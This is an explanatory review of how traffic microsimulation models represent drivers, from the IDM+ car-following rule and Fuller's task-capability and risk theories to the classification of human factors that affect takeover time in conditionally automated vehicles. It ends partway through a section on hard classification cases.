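# Human-factors frameworks for traffic modelling: how they classify drivers, and how far they apply to takeover of automated vehicles

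## How traffic models represent a driver

Traffic microsimulation simulates road traffic on a computer, moving each vehicle individually. Engineers and researchers use it to test road layouts, traffic rules and new vehicle technologies before introducing them. For instance, in *Evaluation and modelling of the traffic flow effects of truck platooning*, Calvert, Schakel and van Arem (2019) simulated trucks that follow one another at very short gaps under electronic control. They found that such convoys might slightly impair traffic on a road with spare capacity, and impair it much more on a saturated one. Experiments on real roads could not feasibly have tested the same range of conditions.

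Traffic models usually represent each driver with a short mathematical rule, and most of these rules describe a driver who sees everything, judges it correctly and never tires. Human-factors frameworks are meant to account for human factors, the properties of people that affect how they drive, from age and temperament to fatigue and mental workload. Researchers sort these properties into demographics, personal traits, driver states and cognitive constructs. A framework specifies which properties matter and how they affect one another, and the more ambitious frameworks express them as equations that a simulation can run. Researchers now want to apply the same frameworks to a newer situation, in which an automated vehicle hands control back to a person who may have been reading.

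### What goes in and what comes out

A simulated driver usually combines a car-following model, which controls speed within the lane, with a lane-change model. The car-following model calculates an acceleration from the vehicle's own speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the difference between the two vehicles' speeds. The program applies that acceleration for a short time step, moves all the vehicles accordingly and repeats the process. *LMRS* (Schakel, Knoop and van Arem, 2012), a paper on lane changing that also sets out the car-following rule used below, uses steps of half a second.

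Simulated traffic jams arise when many vehicles follow a simple driving rule at once, without being programmed in. *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, 2000) introduced the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and tested it against data from German freeways. The researchers used as input only the flows and speeds that detectors had measured at the two ends of a stretch, in some cases 13 km long. Between those ends, the simulated traffic broke down in qualitatively the same patterns as the real traffic, although all the simulated vehicles were identical and the researchers varied only one parameter, the time headway.

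Car-following models differ in the goal they assign to the driver. *Car-Following Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) summarises Peter Gipps's model as one in which the driver chooses a speed that still allows a safe stop behind the vehicle ahead. In "optimal velocity" models, the driver accelerates towards the speed that suits the current gap. In the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the driver tries to reach a preferred speed while keeping a preferred gap.

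### The IDM+ rule and a worked case

Schakel and colleagues use a slightly altered version, the IDM+. It is also the rule on which van Lint and Calvert (2018), in *A generic multi-level framework for microscopic traffic simulation*, tried out their human-factors framework. In standard form the acceleration is

$$\dot v = a\,\min\left[\,1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta},\;\; 1-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right]$$

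where $v$ is the vehicle's speed and $s$ is the gap to the leader. The desired gap $s^*$ is

$$s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

and $\Delta v$ is the approach speed, the follower's speed minus the leader's. It is positive when the follower is closing in, which makes the desired gap longer. (Van Lint and Calvert print the rule with the gap ratio upside down and the speed difference reversed. Anyone who coded that version literally would get drivers who brake as the gap opens.)

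The other symbols are the driver's parameters. The table gives three sets of values for them: van Lint and Calvert's base case, the values Schakel and colleagues used for cars after calibration on the A20 freeway near Rotterdam, and the typical highway values for the IDM from Treiber and Kesting's textbook chapter, *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies*.

| Parameter | Meaning | van Lint and Calvert | Schakel and colleagues | Treiber and Kesting |
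|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | desired speed on an empty road | 35 m/s | 34.4 m/s (mean) | 33.3 m/s |
| $T$ | desired headway, the time gap kept to the leader | 1.2 s | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| $s_0$ | standstill distance, the gap kept in a stationary queue | 8 m | 3 m | 2 m |
| $a$ | maximum acceleration | 3 m/s² | 1.25 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| $b$ | comfortable deceleration | 3 m/s² | 2.09 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
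| $\delta$ | exponent: how late the driver eases off when nearing the desired speed | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose a driver with van Lint and Calvert's values is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 60 m behind a leader at the same speed. The approach speed is zero, so the last part of the desired gap is also zero and $s^*$ = 8 + 20 × 1.2 = 32 m. The speed term is 1 − (20/35)⁴ ≈ 0.893, and the gap term is 1 − (32/60)² ≈ 0.716. The model uses the smaller term, so the driver accelerates at 3 × 0.716 ≈ 2.15 m/s².

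That is brisk, mostly because the maximum acceleration is high. With the Rotterdam values, the same situation gives about 1.0 m/s². If the gap in the original case were 32 m, the driver would hold a steady speed. Beyond about 98 m, the speed term becomes the smaller one and the leader no longer has any influence. With a leader at only 15 m/s, the acceleration falls to about 1.0 m/s², and with one at 10 m/s, the follower brakes gently, at about 0.6 m/s².

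The original IDM subtracts both ratios from 1 instead of taking the smaller term, and would give 1.83 m/s² here. The difference matters more near the desired speed. At 33 m/s this driver's desired gap is 47.6 m, but a line of such drivers would settle about 104 m apart under the original IDM. Schakel and colleagues switched to the minimum partly because gaps this wide would make the simulated road carry too little traffic.

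### The driver the rule describes

In these equations, the gap the driver perceives is always the true gap. The driver also reacts without delay, because the acceleration at each instant depends on the situation at that same instant. At 20 m/s, a driver who responded one second late would have covered 20 m, a third of the gap in the worked case. The parameters stay fixed too, so a driver who wants a headway of 1.2 s at the start of the trip still wants it an hour later. Treiber and Kesting accept that the IDM therefore resembles adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car's distance automatically, more closely than it resembles a human being.

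Real drivers look ahead and anticipate, so van Lint and Calvert argue that a reaction time of zero can represent a driver whose anticipation fully makes up for a slow response. They consider this reasonable even in dense traffic, but the assumption applies to drivers who are paying attention.

The rule is also designed to prevent collisions. Suppose the leader in the worked case were standing still, 60 m ahead. Constant braking at $v^2/(2s)$ = 3.33 m/s² would just avoid an impact. Because this exceeds the comfortable 3 m/s², the rule treats the situation as critical and brakes harder than necessary, at about 5.1 m/s², which reduces the braking required afterwards. In the IDM, which has the same braking term, Treiber and Kesting found accidents only with very unrealistic parameters under specific circumstances. They regard avoiding accidents as a requirement for any good car-following model.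 In their view, traffic-flow models describe normal driving, and accidents nearly always come from exceptional mistakes outside it.

An idealised driver is adequate for questions about traffic flow, such as where a queue will form. Treiber and Kesting compared simulated detector readings with real ones from the Autobahn A5 near Frankfurt and found almost quantitative agreement in speed, flow and density.

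### Why safety and mixed traffic changed the requirements

Analysts increasingly want to use microsimulation to assess road safety by predicting accidents, or near misses as a proxy for them. A model whose drivers cannot crash is no use for this. Modellers can make collisions possible by adding a reaction time or random errors of perception, but the number of collisions then depends on how much error they chose to add. To learn when real drivers get into trouble, modellers need to represent what causes drivers' errors.

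Mixed traffic, where automated and human-driven vehicles share the road, raises a different difficulty. Van Lint and Calvert point to a paradox: traffic simulations have always been able to simulate automated vehicles, but now that such vehicles exist, the models of human drivers need more work. If both kinds of vehicle follow the IDM+, they differ only in a few parameter values. People may also drive differently around automated vehicles, so knowing how those vehicles behave is not enough to predict how the traffic will behave.

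Evidence suggests that the idealised driver does not reproduce ordinary human behaviour when vehicles cut in at short gaps, and not always because it is too skilful. Calvert and colleagues cite research in which drivers were willing to cut between two trucks only 17.5 m apart at about 100 km/h. Treiber and Kesting simulated a car cutting in 10 m ahead of another, both travelling at 120 km/h. The IDM briefly applies emergency braking, as though the car in front might stop dead. Treiber and Kesting argue that human drivers assume it will not, and treat the situation as only mildly critical.

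In conditional automation, Level 3 on the scale of the engineering body SAE, the vehicle drives itself under set conditions. The driver may look away but must resume control when the vehicle issues a takeover request. The time budget is the time from that request until the vehicle reaches the limit of what its automation can handle. At a steady 30 m/s, a request 210 m before the limit leaves 7 s. The IDM+ has no term for a driver who is distracted when the request comes, for example by a video.

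### Three levels of driving

Following the vehicle ahead is only part of driving. In 1985 the Dutch psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels, a division that traffic modellers still use. The strategic level covers planning, such as the choice of route. At the tactical level, drivers carry out manoeuvres and deal with other road users, for example by overtaking or accepting a gap in crossing traffic. The operational level is the moment-to-moment control of the vehicle, which Salvucci (2006), in *Modeling Driver Behavior*, describes as manipulating control inputs for stable driving.

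The levels are connected, and some behaviour fits more than one. The IDM+ computes acceleration, which is operational, but its desired speed and headway look more like tactical preferences. The distinction is useful because a human factor can affect behaviour at either level. In van Lint and Calvert's account, a driver who takes a phone call may misjudge the distance to the car ahead, which is an operational failure, and may also make a tactical decision to slow down so that the drive is easier. These two effects have opposite consequences for safety. Van Lint and Calvert leave the strategic level out of their framework, as do car-following models generally.

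### Differences between drivers and within one driver

Drivers differ from one another (inter-driver differences), and the same driver changes over time (intra-driver differences). Ossen and Hoogendoorn (2011), in *Heterogeneity In Car-Following Behavior*, studied inter-driver differences by fitting eight car-following models to vehicle movements recorded from a helicopter. Car drivers differed considerably in how strongly they responded to gaps and speed differences. They also differed in which of these they responded to, so different models suited different drivers. Adjusting the parameters of a single model may therefore not capture the full variety. Truck drivers followed more steadily than car drivers. There were signs that car drivers wanted a shorter headway behind a truck than behind another car, which suggests that preferences depend on the situation as well as the person.

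A modeller can bring such differences into a simulation in two ways. The first, exogenous modelling, sets them from outside. In its simplest form, each driver receives fixed parameters, possibly drawn at random. Schakel and colleagues drew the desired speeds of car drivers from a normal distribution with a mean of 123.7 km/h and a standard deviation of 12 km/h, so about two thirds of drivers wanted to travel at 112 to 136 km/h. This produces differences between drivers with almost no extra work. Exogenous inputs can also vary over time, as when a modeller adds a drifting random error to the perceived gap. This shows how misjudgement affects traffic, but it doesn't explain why a driver misjudges at one moment and not at another.

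In endogenous modelling the simulation itself computes how the driver changes. Van Lint and Calvert write this in general form as

$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} = h(\gamma, S, \omega)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the driver's current reaction time and response parameters, $S$ is what the driver responds to, such as gaps and speeds, and $\omega$ is the surrounding conditions, such as visibility. The function $h$ represents the driver's psychology.

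In the worked case, raising the desired headway from 1.2 s to 1.8 s increases the desired gap to 44 m and reduces the acceleration from 2.15 to about 1.39 m/s². In an exogenous model, the longer headway could represent a cautious driver who keeps it for the whole trip. It could instead represent the original driver in an endogenous model, who has raised the headway because traffic has just become demanding and will return to 1.2 s when it eases. Both drivers behave identically at that instant, so telling them apart requires a longer record of the same driver and the traffic conditions at the time.

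Endogenous models are therefore harder to calibrate from data than ordinary models, which are already hard to calibrate. The combined lane-changing and car-following model of Schakel and colleagues has 20 parameters, which they judged too many to calibrate. They fixed some and estimated the rest in stages, but still found that a range of values fitted the measurements about equally well. Each psychological mechanism adds parameters and needs a theory of what makes drivers change. Van Lint and Calvert, like several modellers before them, took their theory largely from the psychologist Ray Fuller, who described driving as a balance between what the task demands and what the driver is capable of.

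## Fuller's account of driving as demand against capability

Fuller introduced the Task-Capability Interface model in 2000. It compares task demand, which is what driving requires of the driver at a given moment, with capability, which is what the driver can then deliver. Van Lint and Calvert call capability "task capacity". While capability exceeds demand, the driver is in control. When demand exceeds capability, the driver loses control, and the result is a collision or a lucky escape, for example because someone else swerves. Lewis-Evans's doctoral thesis, *Testing models of driver behaviour* (2012), reviews the successive versions of Fuller's model and tests them experimentally. Lewis-Evans notes that performance already begins to suffer as demand approaches capability.

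Demand depends on the road, the weather, other road users, and the vehicle's characteristics, position, path and speed. Capability depends on the driver's physiology, training and experience, and can be temporarily reduced by fatigue, alcohol or emotion.

Psychologists call driving a self-paced task because drivers can change their speed and their distance from the vehicle ahead, although they cannot change the weather or, once they have chosen a route, the road. Kashifi (2025), in *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions*, explains that speed and distance determine how much time a driver has to notice a hazard, understand it, decide what to do and act. At 20 m/s, a driver covers a 60 m gap in 3 s. Speeding up to 30 m/s cuts this to 2 s, and so does closing the gap to 40 m at the original speed. Slowing down or dropping back therefore makes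 it easier to drive during a phone call. Ending the call would also reduce demand, and Oliver Carsten has objected that Fuller's theory concentrates too much on speed and path as the means of adjustment.

### The margin a driver perceives

Control depends on actual demand and capability, but drivers can act only on their estimates of them. Suppose that, on an arbitrary scale, a road demands 80 and a rested driver has a capability of 100. Fatigue reduces the capability to 75. A driver who does not notice the fatigue still perceives a margin of 20 and sees no reason to slow down, although the real margin is −5. Misjudging demand has the same effect. If a wet bend demands 110 but looks like 80, even the rested driver is 10 short. Drivers who overestimate demand or underestimate their capability drive more cautiously than they need to.

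Experience seems to improve these estimates. Kochi and colleagues (2023), whose experiment Kashifi summarises, found that inexperienced drivers tended to underestimate difficulty compared with experienced ones. Among the experienced drivers, perceived difficulty correlated strongly with the objective safety margin. People may also overrate themselves. When Lewis-Evans asked participants in a driving simulator to estimate crashes at various speeds, they expected "a driver just like them" to start crashing at lower speeds than they would themselves.

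### From task difficulty to felt risk

The Task-Capability Interface model describes when drivers lose control, but not how they usually avoid it. Fuller and Santos proposed task-difficulty homeostasis in 2002 to explain this. A task is difficult when demand takes up most of the driver's capability. Drivers prefer a certain range of difficulty and act when the difficulty they perceive falls outside it. If the drive becomes too hard, they slow down or increase their headway. If it is too easy, as on a straight and empty motorway, they may speed up.

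"Homeostasis" means stability by staying the same, as when a thermostat holds a room at one temperature. But the preferred range could already change in this version, even during a single journey, because it depended on drivers' views of their own capability, how much effort they were willing to make and the purpose of the trip. Someone late for a train might accept a harder drive than usual.

In 2008 Fuller revised the theory and renamed it risk allostasis, where "allostasis" means stability through change. The new name emphasised that the target can move, but the bigger revision concerned what drivers monitor. In the earlier theory, a feeling of risk was a warning that appeared near the edge of the preferred range of difficulty. In the later one, drivers always feel some level of risk, use it to gauge difficulty, and try to keep that feeling within a preferred range. This feeling is distinct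 from an estimate of the probability of a crash.

One reason for the revision was an experiment, described below. The other was neurologist Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that learned bodily reactions can steer decisions before a person becomes aware of them. Lewis-Evans considers this poor support for constant monitoring, because in Damasio's account the bodily reaction occurs in response to a particular stimulus rather than continuously.

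### Rival accounts of what drivers regulate

Gerald Wilde's risk homeostasis theory, published in 1976, is one of the best-known alternatives. Wilde held that drivers weigh the costs and benefits of risky and careful behaviour to set a target level of accident risk, and that they keep returning to it. An earlier version of the idea, reprinted in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), is that better brakes alone do not make driving safer, because drivers learn the new stopping distance and leave the same relative margin as before.

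Wilde's theory led to the extreme conclusion that widening a road could not make it safer, because drivers would use up the gain, for instance by speeding. But improvements in car design have made roads safer, which is strong evidence that drivers do not use up the whole gain. Researchers widely accept the weaker claim that drivers sometimes use up part of it. Carsten argued that Fuller's theory of risk allostasis was extremely similar to Wilde's and no more useful. Fuller replied that objective accident risk plays no role in his theory, and that drivers do not set their preferred level of felt risk by calculating benefits and drawbacks.

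Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala had argued instead, in their zero-risk theory of 1974, that drivers normally feel no risk. In their account, drivers have learned how much time and space to leave, and they feel risk only when they breach one of these safety margins. They then try to get rid of the feeling, unless a strong enough motive leads them to tolerate it.

Critics, including Fuller, asked how drivers could notice that risk was too high without constantly monitoring it. Lewis-Evans answers on the theory's behalf that drivers monitor the driving task itself, for example the time left before they would hit the car ahead, and feel risk when that time gets too short.

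Fuller had once held a similar position. In the 1984 paper *A Conceptualization of Driving Behaviour as Threat Avoidance*, he argued that a driver's response to a sign of possible danger depends on the rewards and punishments for each possible response. Drivers can learn unsafe habits this way, because risky driving rarely leads to a crash. A driver who has cut the same blind bend for years without meeting another car has learned that doing so saves time and does no harm.

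Summala later developed zero-risk theory into the multiple comfort zone model (2005). In the model, drivers try to stay within several limits at once, including their safety margins and adequate progress towards their destination. They do enough to meet their goals without looking for the best possible result. For example, Summala points out in *Traffic psychology theories* that drivers do not continually correct the smallest deviations from the middle of the lane, the way a simple automatic controller would. Drivers are in a mildly pleasant state while they stay within the limits, but Summala insists that this comfort is a by-product and that they do not aim for it directly.

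### What drivers report in experiments

If drivers feel risk at all speeds, their ratings of it should rise steadily with speed, even below the speed they prefer. If they start to feel risk only past a threshold, the ratings should stay low and flat up to about the preferred speed and then climb.

Fuller, McHugh and Pender (2008) showed participants videos of a residential road, a dual carriageway and a rural road, digitally altered so that the apparent speed increased in steps of 5 mph. After each clip, participants rated how difficult the drive would be and how much risk they would feel, and estimated how often they would lose control or crash. Difficulty and felt risk both rose almost in a straight line with speed (r² = 0.98) and correlated strongly with each other (r = 0.81), although the researchers had expected only difficulty to rise steadily. The crash estimates stayed flat at first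 and then rose. These results persuaded Fuller that felt risk was a continuous gauge. Kinnear, Stradling and McVey repeated the experiment with learners, inexperienced drivers and experienced drivers, and ratings rose steadily in all three groups.

Both teams presented the speeds in ascending order, which may have encouraged participants to give ascending ratings. Fuller has said that other orders produced the same result. Lewis-Evans and Rothengatter nevertheless randomised the order, and used a driving simulator instead of video. They covered the speedometer and had 47 students experience nine fixed speeds on each of two roads. The speeds ranged from 20 to 100 km/h on a residential street and from 80 to 160 km/h on a dual carriageway. Felt risk was rated on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant no risk.

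Average ratings of risk and difficulty stayed between 1 and 2 until about 50 km/h on the residential street and 110 km/h on the dual carriageway, and then rose. When participants could choose their own speed, they averaged 58 and 117 km/h, close to the speeds at which the ratings began to rise.

Two further experiments produced similar patterns. In the first, 40 people followed a car at 50 km/h, at fixed headways from 4.0 s down to 0.5 s. Their ratings changed little until the headway fell to about 2 s. In the second, 53 students drove at the speed they found most comfortable. The simulator then raised or lowered that speed by up to 30 km/h, or left it unchanged, and they had to hold the resulting speed for a minute. The table gives the share of the variation in ratings (r²) that speed or headway explains, first for the easier part of each range and then for the harder part.

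| What the researchers varied | Easier part | Harder part | r² for felt risk | r² for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, residential street (participant steering) | 20–40 km/h | 50 km/h and above | 0.00, then 0.51 | 0.00, then 0.48 |
| Speed, dual carriageway (participant steering) | 80–100 km/h | 110–160 km/h | 0.00, then 0.34 | 0.00, then 0.32 |
| Headway at 50 km/h (right-hand side of the road) | 4.0–2.5 s | 2.0–0.5 s | 0.03, then 0.33 | 0.02, then 0.15 |
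| Speed relative to the driver's preference | −30 to −10 km/h | 0 to +30 km/h | 0.07, then 0.26 | 0.00, then 0.26 |

Part of the contrast in the speed experiments is statistical, because a narrower range of speeds weakens any correlation. On the residential street, the easier part contains three speeds and the harder part six. But if felt risk had risen at a constant rate, with the same scatter throughout, speed would still have explained roughly a fifth of the variation in the easier part, and it explained none. In the headway experiment, the two parts cover equally wide ranges, so this effect does not create a contrast there.

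Lewis-Evans also treats the weaker correlations in the simulator as a departure from Fuller's 0.98. That comparison is less convincing, because a correlation so close to 1 was presumably calculated from ratings averaged over all participants, which removes individual differences.

The third experiment also included a harder version, in which participants had to hold the set speed while doing mental arithmetic. Every 1.8 s they heard a number and added it to the one before. This raised their difficulty ratings by between 0.7 and 2 points, depending on the speed, but the ratings still began to climb at around the preferred speed. Participants who were trying to drive more slowly than they preferred tended to speed up while doing the arithmetic. On Fuller's account, people who find a task harder than they would like should make it easier, but these drivers did the opposite. Lewis-Evans suggests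 that the arithmetic took the attention they needed to hold an unusual speed, so they fell back on habit. The instructions limit what this result can prove, though, because participants had to hold a set speed rather than choose a comfortable level of difficulty.

Most of the participants were young, and the simulated roads in the two speed experiments had no other traffic. Felt risk also rose slightly in the easier part of two experiments, which a supporter of Fuller could read as a faint but continuous signal. Lewis-Evans attributes this rise to the questions, which prompt people to look for feelings they would not otherwise notice. Even so, the results fit a feeling of risk that starts at a threshold better than one that rises continuously with difficulty, at least for conscious feelings.

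The simulator experiments cannot show whether drivers respond to difficulty or to risk. In the first experiment, ratings of difficulty, felt risk and effort correlated with one another at 0.81 to 0.91. Summala has suggested that participants confuse difficulty with risk when asked to rate both.

### Whether the theory can be wrong

It is not clear that Fuller's theory rules out these results, so they may not refute it. Nobody has established how wide a driver's preferred range is or what sets it, so the theory could fit several responses to a harder road. A driver who does not react may have a wide range, one who slows down may have a narrow range, and one who speeds up may have a new target. In 2011 Fuller added that drivers may be unaware of their feelings of risk for much of the time. Constant monitoring would then be compatible with flat ratings as well as rising ones.

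Fuller also argued that risk allostasis could accommodate Summala's model by treating safety margins as part of perceived difficulty and motives as influences on the target. This makes it hard to design a test to distinguish the two theories. According to Summala, a common view is that researchers across the field have not derived testable hypotheses from their theories, and so cannot test them against one another.

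Lewis-Evans faced this problem in a fourth experiment, which exposed drivers in a simulator to emotional pictures, masked so that the drivers would not consciously see them. Participants usually drove faster on their second run, but the increase was smaller when that run contained the negative pictures. The effect appeared mainly among women. Lewis-Evans concedes that the result does not help to decide between Summala's account and Fuller's. The pictures could have pushed drivers across an emotional threshold, as a supporter of Summala might say, or raised felt risk so that drivers slowed down to restore their preferred level, as a supporter of Fuller might say.

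Broughton and colleagues (2009) derived a definite prediction from task-difficulty homeostasis in a study of motorcyclists. Because motorcyclists dislike braking and other road users often fail to see them, the researchers expected riders to find towns more difficult than car drivers do, and therefore to speed less there than car drivers. Motorcyclists' own reports agreed with this prediction, but speeds measured in the United Kingdom did not. Motorcyclists broke urban speed limits about as often as car drivers, and more often exceeded them by a large amount. Broughton and colleagues questioned how the government had collected the speed data and speculated about riders' personalities. These explanations may be correct, but they did not come from the theory.

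Fuller's supporters can reply that a movable target is still testable if researchers measure it before the test. Fuller and colleagues have suggested that different types of driver have different preferred ranges, which researchers could try to measure. The experiment on preferred speeds partly did this by establishing each participant's preferred speed before changing it. A simulation based on the theory also needs explicit values for demand, capacity and the tolerated level of difficulty, and recorded driving can then show that those values are wrong. But if modellers choose a new target for every set of recordings, the original objection still applies. Kashifi also warns that the relationships van Lint and Calvert use to calculate task demand still lack empirical verification, and that some of the inputs are difficult to observe.

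The dispute over whether drivers respond to risk continuously or only past a threshold may matter less in traffic simulation than in psychology. Van Lint and Calvert cite risk allostasis, but in their framework drivers may adapt their behaviour once total task demand exceeds task capacity. Kashifi's model has a similar trigger, but also allows for risk-taking drivers who do not adapt even then. Both models are closer to the threshold account than to the continuous regulation Fuller proposed.

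### What capability consists of

Researchers also need to measure capability independently of crashes. If a crash is the only evidence that demand exceeded capability, then saying that demand exceeded capability doesn't explain the crash. Fuller's breakdown of capability gives researchers some idea of what to measure.

The breakdown starts with physiological characteristics such as reaction time and mental processing speed. Education, training and driving experience add knowledge and skill. Together these make up the driver's competence, which is fairly stable and is the most the driver could achieve. From competence Fuller subtracts "human factor variables", which include fatigue, intoxication, emotional state, attitudes and motivation. Traffic modellers commonly use the term "human factor" more broadly, to include reaction time as well.

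Competence therefore accounts mainly for differences between drivers, and the human factor variables account mainly for changes within one driver. A rested novice and a drowsy driver with twenty years' experience could have the same capability, but the novice would need practice to improve it and the experienced driver would need sleep. Researchers who study takeovers from automation have since regrouped these components.

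Motivation is hard to treat only as a factor in capability. A driver in a hurry is not necessarily less capable, but may drive faster, which increases task demand. Fuller's 2005 diagram of the Task-Capability Interface included this effect by showing that human factors influence speed and position, on the demand side, as well as capability. Later versions omit this link, so they show hurry only as reducing capability. Motivation also plays a role in task-difficulty homeostasis, because the goals of a journey help set the range of difficulty that the driver will accept.

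## Sorting driver factors into demographics, traits, states and constructs

Many driver factors, such as motivation, could go in more than one place in a model. Traffic modellers first sorted these factors by what each one changes in a car-following model. Takeover researchers later sorted them by the kind of information each one gives about the driver, using four classes: demographic factors, personal traits, driver states and cognitive constructs.

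### Sorting by perception and response

In 2014 Saifuzzaman and Zheng reviewed human factors in car-following models and listed the main ones. Van Lint and Calvert adapted the list in 2018 by dividing it between perception and response. Drivers perceive quantities such as gaps and speed differences on the road, then respond to them by accelerating or braking.

Six items in the adapted list belong to perception: reaction time, errors in estimating distance and speed, thresholds below which drivers don't notice changes, looking past the nearest vehicle, predicting how the situation will develop, and distraction. Five belong to response: sensitivity to gaps and speed differences, preferences such as desired speed and headway, sensitivity to context, inertia, and aggressiveness or willingness to take risks.

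This arrangement shows a modeller which part of the program to change. A perception error changes the gap entered into the IDM+, while a preference changes the gap the driver wants. Both can have the same effect on acceleration. The driver in the earlier example is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m behind a leader at the same speed. If the driver overestimates the gap by 10%, the acceleration rises from 2.15 to about 2.3 m/s². It also rises to about 2.3 m/s² if the driver judges the gap correctly but wants a headway of 1.05 s instead of 1.2 s.

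Perception thresholds and inertia are just as hard to tell apart. A driver who does not react when the gap grows by a metre may not have noticed, or may have noticed but not bothered. Van Lint and Calvert cite Wiedemann's 1974 model as an example of both.

Van Lint and Calvert accept that their division is a simplification. Cognitive scientists distinguish further steps between perception and response, but van Lint and Calvert judged that researchers did not understand these well enough to model them in detail. Their list also omits age, gender and fatigue, which are possible reasons why the terms in a car-following rule differ, rather than terms themselves. They acknowledge that fatigue and emotional state matter, but wanted a framework simple enough for simulating large, congested networks.

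### Collecting the determinants of takeover time

Takeover researchers instead start from an outcome and look for whatever influences it. The outcome is often takeover time, the time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s across the 520 cases that Zhang, de Winter and colleagues gathered from the literature in 2019.

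In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) collected the factors that influence takeover time and called them determinants. They searched two databases for work published from 2010 to 2025 and found 277 records. Removing 74 duplicates and 103 papers on other subjects left 100 articles.

Liang and colleagues took determinants from five existing reviews and then from 13 further studies. The reviews overlapped only partly because they had different aims. For example, one pooled measurements of takeover time, while another covered models of driver behaviour. The further studies mainly added human factors such as situation awareness, a driver's grasp of what is happening around the vehicle and what will happen next. Liang and colleagues then standardised the terms and merged subcategories, which left 23 determinants. That number depends partly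 on how much they chose to merge.

The list does not show which determinants matter most. Liang and colleagues explain that experiments on the same determinant use different settings and can reach different results. Researchers cannot realistically test all the determinants together, and many are so closely connected that it is hard to vary one without changing another.

To organise the list, they turned to Fuller's model. Some determinants affect how much a takeover demands, and others affect how capable the driver is of meeting that demand. For the demand side, they adapted a six-layer description of automated-driving scenarios by Weber and colleagues (2019) into four groups:

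- traffic infrastructure, such as the type of road
- driving context, such as how critical the situation is and how other road users interact with the vehicle
- environmental conditions, such as the weather
- automation features, such as the time budget and whether the request is a sound, a visual signal or a vibration.

Two of the determinants, simulator fidelity and repeated exposure, fit awkwardly into this scheme. Liang's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2026), which contains a version of the review, puts both under driving context. Simulator fidelity is how realistic a driving simulator is, so it describes the experiment rather than the traffic situation. Repeated exposure means that the driver has already been through takeovers. If the tenth takeover on the same stretch of road is quicker than the first, the driver has probably learned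 from the earlier ones. In Fuller's model, that learning would belong to capability. A modeller who counted it as demand would have to make the road easier for that one driver each time they returned to it.

### Four classes of capability

Fuller divided capability into knowledge, skill and other human factors. Liang and colleagues call this division ambiguous for takeovers but give no example. One possible example is someone who has driven for twenty years without ever taking back control from an automated vehicle, since it is unclear how much of that knowledge and skill should count. Fuller's third category also groups together the effects of alcohol, which wear off within a day or so, and attitudes that may last for decades.

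They replaced Fuller's division with four classes, drawing on Sharma and colleagues' 2018 framework of human factors in traffic modelling, which appeared in a chapter on mixed traffic. The table shows the version in Liang's thesis, and its lists of examples are incomplete.

| Class | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic factors | information that distinguishes groups of drivers | age, gender, education level, income |
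| Personal traits | lasting characteristics that a person has developed over time | anticipation, trust, driving experience, driver skill, driving style |
| Driver states | the driver's physical and mental condition in the current situation | alcohol consumption, non-driving task, fatigue, drowsiness, driver readiness |
| Cognitive constructs | concepts that describe information processing and motivation | mental workload, situation awareness, intention to act or adapt |

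Liang links the classes through long-term and short-term memory. Demographic factors and traits are fairly stable and relate to long-term memory, which supplies the knowledge that guides states and constructs. States and constructs mainly affect short-term memory, but can gradually reshape traits. This account of memory is loose, since a driver's age is not stored in memory and alcohol affects much more than short-term memory. It is still useful because it includes influence in both directions. For instance, after several smooth takeovers, a driver may trust automation more from then on.

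Workload is harder to place. In Liang's account, drivers recognise how much mental work a takeover will require by comparing perceived demand with perceived capability. Workload therefore depends on capability, but the table lists it among the factors that determine capability. In a simulation that followed both ideas literally, workload and capability would each have to be calculated from the other.

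Van Lint and Calvert avoid this loop. They set each driver's task capacity separately and divide task demand by it to get what they call task saturation. A driver with a capacity of 1 who faces a demand of 0.8 has a saturation of 0.8. Saturation can affect how the driver perceives and responds to traffic without changing capacity.

Liang and colleagues formed the four classes on conceptual grounds. They expect the scheme to help researchers predict takeover time, but they did not test whether factors in the same class have similar effects or whether the four classes predict takeover time better than Fuller's division would.

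### Telling the classes apart

Liang's definitions separate the classes mainly by how long a factor lasts. For borderline cases, it also helps to consider how researchers determine the factor's value and where the factor enters a simulation.

| Class | How fast it changes | How researchers usually find its value | Where it can enter a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic factor | over years, if at all | they record it | as a reason to give groups of drivers different ranges of parameters |
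| Personal trait | over months or years | they infer it from questionnaires or repeated behaviour | as a parameter that stays fixed during a trip |
| Driver state | usually over minutes or hours, sometimes in seconds | they observe signs of it or set it in an experiment | as an input that changes during a trip |
| Cognitive construct | often within seconds | they infer it from ratings, behaviour or bodily signals | as a variable that the simulation calculates from others |

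No single test sorts every factor into the four categories. Speed of change separates age from drowsiness, but it does not separate distraction from workload, because both can change quickly. Researchers infer traits as well as constructs, so a factor that has to be inferred could be either. A factor's place in a simulation reflects the modeller's assumptions about it, which may be wrong.

Measuring instruments do not correspond one-to-one with the classes. Liang and colleagues compare the data that a vehicle could use to predict takeover time. A "user profile" based on questionnaires and past records can cover both demographic factors and traits but cannot follow momentary changes. Steering and pedal sensors show whether the driver is physically ready, cameras show where the driver is looking, and wearable devices such as heart-rate trackers give indirect evidence of the driver's mental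 condition.

Liang and colleagues rate steering and pedal sensors as widely validated but wearable devices as "emerging", meaning the evidence is still preliminary. They describe visual attention as consistently validated in the text but rate it as emerging in their table.

### Five hard cases

**Driving experience** looks like a demographic factor when researchers record it as years since the driving test. Liang counts it as a trait, which makes sense if "experience" means what the driver has learned. Years are a poor measure of learning, because someone who passed the test twenty years ago may hardly have driven since. Years are also hard to separate from age. If everyone in a sample passed the test at 18, years of experience always equal age minus 18, so researchers cannot tell from the data whether a 60-year-old's slow takeover has to do with being 60 or with having held a licence for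 42 years. They would need to include people who learned to drive later, or measure skill directly.

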